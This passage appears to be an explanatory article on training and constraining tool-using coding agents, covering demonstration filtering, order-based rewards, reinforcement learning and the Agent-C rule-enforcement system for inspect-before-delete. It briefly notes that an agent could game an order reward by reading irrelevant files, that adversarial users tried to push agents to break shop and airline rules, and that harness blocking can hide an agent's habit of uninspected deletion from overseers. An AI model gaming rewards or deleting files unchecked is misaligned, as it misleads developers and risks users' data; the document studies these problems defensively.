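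Leaving the student's part of the run out of training mattered for the larger student but not for the smaller one. When the researchers also trained the larger student on its own steps, it scored only 31.8%, almost the same as with no further training. Training on a student's own steps strengthens its existing habits, including bad ones, even if an expert later rescues the run. That would explain the larger student's result, but not why the smaller one was unaffected.

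This method gives little direct correction to a student that starts with the wrong action, such as a deletion, because the student nearly always makes the first call and the loss excludes that call. If the deletion makes the task impossible, the run fails its tests and the developer discards it, including the expert's response. Full expert runs partly correct this because they do train the first call, which may be one reason the mixture worked best.

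### The filter for repeated actions

Lauffer and colleagues also removed successful runs in which the agent took exactly the same action three times in a row or used file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row. This filter removed 8.5% of runs for the smaller student and 3.6% for the larger one.

The smaller student fixed 13.3% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite before this training, 17% after training with the filter, and 11% after training without it. Without the filter, the larger student's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 40.0% to 36.4%. A few repetitive runs can therefore make a student noticeably worse, even though they all passed their tests.

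The evidence is mixed for the obvious explanation, that the students learned to repeat themselves. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the larger student's failures. It labelled about 7% of the failed runs without the filter as stuck in a loop, and about 10% of those with it. The label applied only to runs that ended without a submitted fix, so it would miss a student that read one file 20 times and then submitted a bad fix. Counting repeated actions in the students' runs would test the explanation more directly than a language model's label.

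Dropping the loss on some action tokens, discussed earlier, is another way to weaken an imitated action without rewriting the demonstrations.

### Rewards for a particular order

In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends on the result, but a developer can add points for taking steps in a certain order. Oderinwale used ProcGrep, the trajectory search tool described earlier, to write such a scheme for coding agents.

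| What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|
| Searches or reads at least twice before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Makes an edit | +0.15 |
| Runs a test within five steps after an edit | +0.25 |
| Submits its work | +0.10 |
| Runs a test before the first edit | +0.10 |
| Makes five edits in a row | −0.15 |
| Edits without any earlier search or read | −0.05 |

Under the reward scheme Oderinwale used, an agent that reads two files, edits, tests and submits gets 0.60, and one that skips the reading gets 0.45. Oderinwale scored existing runs with the scheme but did not train a model with it, so the work is an example of how to specify an order but doesn't show that the reward would change the order an agent has learned.

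Scores on existing runs suggest that training on the scheme could go wrong. Claude 3.5 in Agentless, whose fixed procedure suits the scheme, averaged 0.600 and solved 40.7% of its tasks, while Claude 4 averaged only 0.345 but solved 59.0%. Claude 4 lost most of its points because the parser never found a test soon after an edit. The parser may have missed tests run through shell commands, which newer Claude models used for more of their work. If so, training would reward the agent for running tests in a form that the parser recognizes.

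An agent could also earn the exploration points by reading two irrelevant files. To reward useful inspection, the scheme would at least have to check that the agent read a file before changing it.

### Rewards for any valid order

Yue and colleagues did use order in training. Their agent, ParaAgent, writes a plan that lists the available tools, the dependencies between calls and the order in which it will run them. Part of its reward comes from four checks:

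1. The agent has actually found the tools in its plan.
2. The dependencies in the plan match those in a large graph of tools.
3. The planned order respects the graph.
4. The agent's calls follow the plan.

Most of these points count only if the agent also does well on the task. Without that condition, an agent could earn them with an orderly plan that leaves out a tool the task needs. Removing the condition lowered the success rate on ToolBench, one of the two test sets, from 49.7% to 40.6%.

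Removing the reward for plans and dependencies altogether lowered success on ToolBench to 44.6%. On API-Bank, the other test set, success fell from 24% to 18%, a difference of only three tasks out of 50. The agent also took slightly fewer turns. Yue and colleagues suggest that it had begun to make calls before the results those calls depended on were ready. This is plausible, but they infer it from the fewer turns and lower success, not from a count of calls in the wrong order.

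This reward wouldn't remove a preference between `chown` and `chmod`, because it gives the same points for either order. It might also introduce new preferences. Most orderings in the graph are optional, and if the reward checks those too, it trains the agent to treat customs as requirements.

### Does reinforcement learning keep imitated habits?

Reinforcement learning is likely to leave many harmless habits unchanged. If running `chown` first succeeds as often as running `chmod` first, a reward for success favours neither order. Many training methods, including Yue and colleagues', also penalize the agent for moving away from its starting behaviour, which helps preserve an order learned by imitation.

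A harmful habit should weaken, but only if the agent sometimes tries the alternative. Suppose that after imitation training, the agent has a 1% chance of running `stat` before a change. With eight attempts per task, the number Yue and colleagues used, there is about an 8% chance that at least one attempt includes the early `stat`. On the other 92% of tasks, training has nothing to compare the habit with. The reward must also be lower when the habit does harm. An agent that deletes temporary files without checking them first will usually finish its tasks, so a reward based only on finished tasks won't discourage the habit.

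The experimental evidence is indirect. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preparing a small model, the student, for reinforcement learning. In the ordinary method, the student writes and runs its own tool calls, then learns to match a teacher model's probabilities at each token. In the paper's method, the teacher checks the student's text as it is written and replaces any token to which it gives too low a probability. A tool call runs only after the teacher has checked the whole turn.

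On three tests that involve zooming in on parts of an image, students prepared with the new method scored about three points higher on average before reinforcement learning. After both groups received the same amount of reinforcement learning, the lead was about five points, so later training did not erase the difference that imitation had made. But when the researchers counted the best of four attempts on one of the tests, the lead reversed, from 2.6 points ahead to 2.1 points behind. They trained each model only once. They also scored answers, not the order of calls, so the results don't show whether a learned order would persist in the same way.

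Park and colleagues also found that small changes to tool calls can matter a lot. In the image tasks, the teacher's replacements inside tool calls made up only 0.82% of the text the students learned from. When the researchers turned off just those replacements, the students did worse on all six measures than with the ordinary method.

Their method stops bad calls before they run, so the student doesn't see what happens after one. Expert corrections have the opposite drawback. Lauffer and colleagues let the student make mistakes and then show it how to recover. A developer who wants an agent to inspect first, and to recover when it hasn't, may need both kinds of data.

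### An inspect-before-delete rule

The harness can also refuse to run calls in the wrong order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that does this with formal rules. One of their examples requires an agent to open a file before reading it. The same syntax can require it to run `stat` on a file before deleting it:

`Before(delete(path = p1), True, stat(path = p2), p1 == p2)`

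The first two parts say that the rule applies to every deletion, whatever the path. The last two say that an earlier `stat` must have used the same path. In logical notation, for every step t:

delete(p) at step t ⇒ stat(p) at some step t′ < t

Agent-C keeps a record of the calls so far. When the model proposes a new call, a program called a solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C blocks the call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C returns to an earlier point in the text and generates a different call from there. With a model available only through a company's servers, it has to prompt the model again. If several attempts fail, Agent-C adds an error message to the prompt so that the model can try something else.

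A `stat` from 50 calls ago would satisfy the rule even if the file has changed since. A `stat` that returned an error would also satisfy it, unless the developer adds a condition on its output, which Agent-C allows. If the agent can run any shell command, the developer has to make sure that the rule also covers `rm`, scripts and other ways to delete a file.

### Compliance and cost

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The rules required the agent to identify a customer before looking up an order, and they limited refunds and other actions. For each setting, the researchers also wrote 17 tasks in which a user tries to get the agent to break the rules.

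| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Runs that followed all rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary tasks | 93.0% | 100% |
| Airline, ordinary tasks | 70.0% | 100% |
| Shop, users trying to break rules | 23.5% | 100% |
| Airline, users trying to break rules | 47.1% | 100% |

Agent-C should produce perfect compliance because it blocks every call that would break a rule, but this doesn't show that the rules are complete or correct. The completion rates are more informative, and they show that blocking calls didn't stop Claude from getting its work done. With Agent-C, Claude completed 80.5% of the shop tasks and 43.5% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 76.5% and 42.0% without it.

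The main drawback was that tasks took longer. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds instead of 333 (44% longer) and used about 3% more graphics memory. An inspect-before-delete rule could add more or less overhead than this, depending on how often the agent tries to delete something.

### The same disposition behind the rule

Agent-C changes which calls run but not the weights that produce them. A student that tends to delete first will still tend to propose a deletion first, and the habit can return in full if a developer moves the student to a harness without the rule. An instruction in the prompt has the same limitation, and the agent may also ignore it.

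The rule also can't make the agent use what it finds. An agent could run `stat`, see that the file has the wrong owner and no sign of corruption, and delete it anyway. A developer can check for this with the altered `stat` outputs described earlier.

A developer who tests an agent with the rule switched on may also miss its habit of deleting without inspecting first. The executed calls will always show `stat` before a deletion, and when Agent-C generates a replacement call, the rejected one may not appear in the trajectory. The developer should therefore log every rejected call. If the agent proposes an uninspected deletion on 40% of tasks and the harness blocks them all, the trajectories will show the correct order every time, but the log will show that the agent relied on the rule in 40% of tasks.

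The trajectories could still be useful as training data, since each deletion in them follows an inspection. A student trained on them might learn to inspect first even without the rule. The developer would have to test the student with the rule switched off to find out.
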